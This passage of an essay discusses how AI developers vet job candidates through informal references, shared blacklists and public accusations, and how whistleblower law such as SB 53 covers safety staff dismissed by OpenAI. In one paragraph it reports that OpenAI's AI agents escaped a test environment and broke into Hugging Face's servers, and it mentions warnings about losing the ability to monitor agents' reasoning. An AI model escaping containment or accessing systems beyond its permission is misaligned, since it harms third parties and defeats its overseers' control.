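When the human resources department will confirm only dates of employment, a recruiter may instead call someone who worked with the candidate. This is easy in a field as small as AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired three people in January 2026 from Thinking Machines Lab, which is led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Murati announced that her company had "parted ways" with one of them, Barret Zoph. The phrase does not make clear who ended the employment or why, but anyone at OpenAI who wanted to know more about a recruit from Thinking Machines could probably have asked a former colleague.

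A private call can be much more informative than a form. A former teammate can describe how the candidate handled a mistake or whether she followed access rules when they slowed her down. He may also feel freer to talk because he isn't following a company policy or signing a form. But he may have less legal protection than he thinks, because California's provision on references protects a current or former employer. A colleague who speaks only for himself may have to rely on the more general privilege for people who share a legitimate interest.

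Confidential calls can sometimes be traced. Jones denied at trial that he had made the calls, but the judge did not believe him, partly because both people he called had taken notes. One of them, Brian Cosgrave, remembered Jones as "gleeful". A recruiter who hears glee should treat it as a reason to doubt the story, or at least to ask what the speaker saw for himself. Cosgrave instead concluded that Cox had misled him about the agreed reference, and Cox lost his job. Two years later, when another insurer asked about Cox, Cosgrave described him as honest and hard-working.

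A candidate who has not yet resigned faces another danger. If her manager hears that she is looking for work, he may take her off a sensitive project or pass her over for a bonus. If a recruiter calls four of her colleagues and each has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it to somebody, there is about a one-in-three chance that the news gets out. The calls may therefore harm her even if every colleague praises her and the recruiter offers her the job.

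A developer can keep most of the benefit of these calls by following a few rules. It can tell candidates that it may speak to people they have not named, and ask whom it must not contact yet and why. If a candidate says that a former manager harassed her, the recruiter can take that into account when weighing anything he says. The recruiter should structure these calls like any other reference check, and put any serious allegation to the candidate in a form she can answer. If the person making the allegation will not allow this, and no other evidence turns up, the developer should leave the allegation out of its decision.

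### A shared file on staff

Developers that worry about spies might want to go further and share a list of people whom one of them has dismissed. The British construction industry kept such a list for years. The Consulting Association held files on more than 3,000 workers, and more than 40 companies used it to check job applicants. The data protection regulator exposed the list in 2009. Some entries recorded that a worker was active in a trade union or had complained about site safety. The workers generally did not know about the files, so they could not correct an entry or work out why nobody would hire them. Several of the companies later apologised and paid compensation.

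A file on AI staff would presumably begin with people who had stolen code. But whoever writes an entry decides what to call the conduct, and "mishandled confidential information" could describe a spy or a researcher who showed an outside expert a worrying test result. The construction file shows how an employer's list of troublemakers can include people who were trying to prevent accidents. Britain banned blacklists of trade unionists in 2010, but that ban would not by itself protect an AI researcher who had criticised a model's safety tests and had no connection to a union.

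Sharing also multiplies the effect of a mistake. If five developers each wrongly reject one honest candidate in twenty, and their errors are independent, an honest engineer who applies to all five has about one chance in three million of being rejected by all of them. If all five rely on one shared entry, the chance is one in twenty. Their errors are not really independent, because all five may call the same former manager, but a shared file would make that weakness of informal references permanent.

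The American securities industry has a legal shared record. When a broker leaves, the firm files a Form U5 that gives the reason, and other firms can see it. The broker receives a copy, which makes it fairer than the British file, but it can still be very damaging. Seyfarth describes the case of a man named Tilkey, whose form gave a negative reason for his dismissal that he would have had to explain to any prospective employer.

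If AI developers create a register, they should restrict it to theft, sabotage and similar acts that an investigation has established, and exclude opinions about loyalty or attitude. The person concerned should get a copy and a chance to reply before any other company sees the entry. An outside body should hear appeals, and entries should expire. Developers would also have to exclude complaints about safety, including those that turned out to be wrong. Even with these limits, the benefit is doubtful, because as far as anyone has reported, Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan would not have been on such a register when Google and OpenAI hired them.

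### When the former employee is a critic

OpenAI's disputes with its own safety staff show that misconduct can be hard to distinguish from criticism. In April 2024 the company reportedly dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. A recruiter could not tell from the news alone whether either man had given a trade secret to a rival or discussed something harmless with a friend.

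OpenAI's exit agreements at that time required people who left voluntarily to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, as reported in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised, removed the promise from its standard paperwork, released most former staff from it and said it would not take away vested equity.

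Such a promise distorts references. A candidate who has signed one may be unable to explain to her next employer why she left. Her former manager, if he has signed one too, can say that she was difficult but may not feel free to add that the company ignored her warnings about a dangerous model.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

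In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute arose from an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.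 Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

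OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) also quotes the company as referring to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. OpenAI denied firing them or anyone else for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

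Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because their warnings were unwelcome. To find out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material but had not criticised the company.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, the law on AI safety frameworks discussed earlier, protects some safety staff from retaliation. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most advanced models. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel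 for anonymous reports. An older Californian law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency or a superior.

SB 53 does not list non-profit evaluators such as METR as recipients. A safety researcher's warning to her manager may therefore be protected when the same warning to an outside evaluator is not, even if her job was to work with that evaluator. Protection also depends on what she reported. She may be right that her company is neglecting an important line of safety research without having identified a catastrophic danger or a broken law.

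It is also unclear how far SB 53 would help a researcher whose former employer gave her a bad reference months after she left. The law protects a "covered employee", and a court might have to decide whether that includes former employees, much as the Supreme Court did in Robinson's case. The Court's reasons apply here too, because a researcher who expects her employer to ruin her next job application has good reason to keep a safety warning to herself.

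### How a future employer should weigh the accusation

A developer may want to hire a safety researcher whom another company has publicly accused of a breach of trust. The accusation is some evidence against her, since the company has seen its own records and risks a lawsuit if it lied. That evidence is weaker the more often such companies accuse people who did nothing seriously wrong.

When a company says it dismissed someone for mishandling confidential information, that can be weaker evidence against an outspoken critic than against someone the company had no other reason to remove. Suppose that one safety researcher in a hundred seriously mishandles confidential information, and the company dismisses 80% of those who do. If it also wrongly dismisses one in 200 innocent researchers, about 62% of those it dismisses are guilty. If it wrongly dismisses one in 50 innocent critics, and the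 other rates are the same, only about 29% of the critics it dismisses are guilty. These figures are invented and are not estimates for OpenAI.

The developer should first ask the researcher what happened, including what her former employer told her and whether she had a chance to respond. With her agreement, it could then ask the employer which policy she broke, what kind of information was involved, who received it and whether she had permission. A company that has investigated thoroughly should be able to answer at least some of these questions without revealing a secret. If the company will only repeat that it lost trust in her, the developer has learned little more than it could from the news.

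A candidate accused of sharing a former employer's confidential document with an outside organisation may be unable to defend herself fully. To prove that the document was harmless, she might have to show it to the developer, a competitor of the company that owns it, and so commit the offence she is accused of. The developer should not ask her to do this or count her refusal against her, because a candidate who protects a former employer's secrets under such pressure is showing the restraint the job requires. A lawyer whom both companies trust could read the document and report only whether it supports the accusation. The organisation that received it might also be able to confirm what it was, if its own confidentiality agreement allows.

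The recipient and the motive matter as well as the breach. A researcher who sold training methods to a rival has shown that she will betray an employer for money, and no developer should give her access to its weights. One who told an outside safety evaluator too much might do so again if she thought her new employer was hiding a danger. A developer can reasonably take that risk into account, and can reduce it by agreeing with her in writing what she may share with evaluators and whom she should ask when unsure.

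A developer that automatically rejected dismissed critics would also teach its own staff that a person who speaks up may lose this job and the next one. It depends on those staff to report a colleague who behaves suspiciously or a model that does something dangerous.
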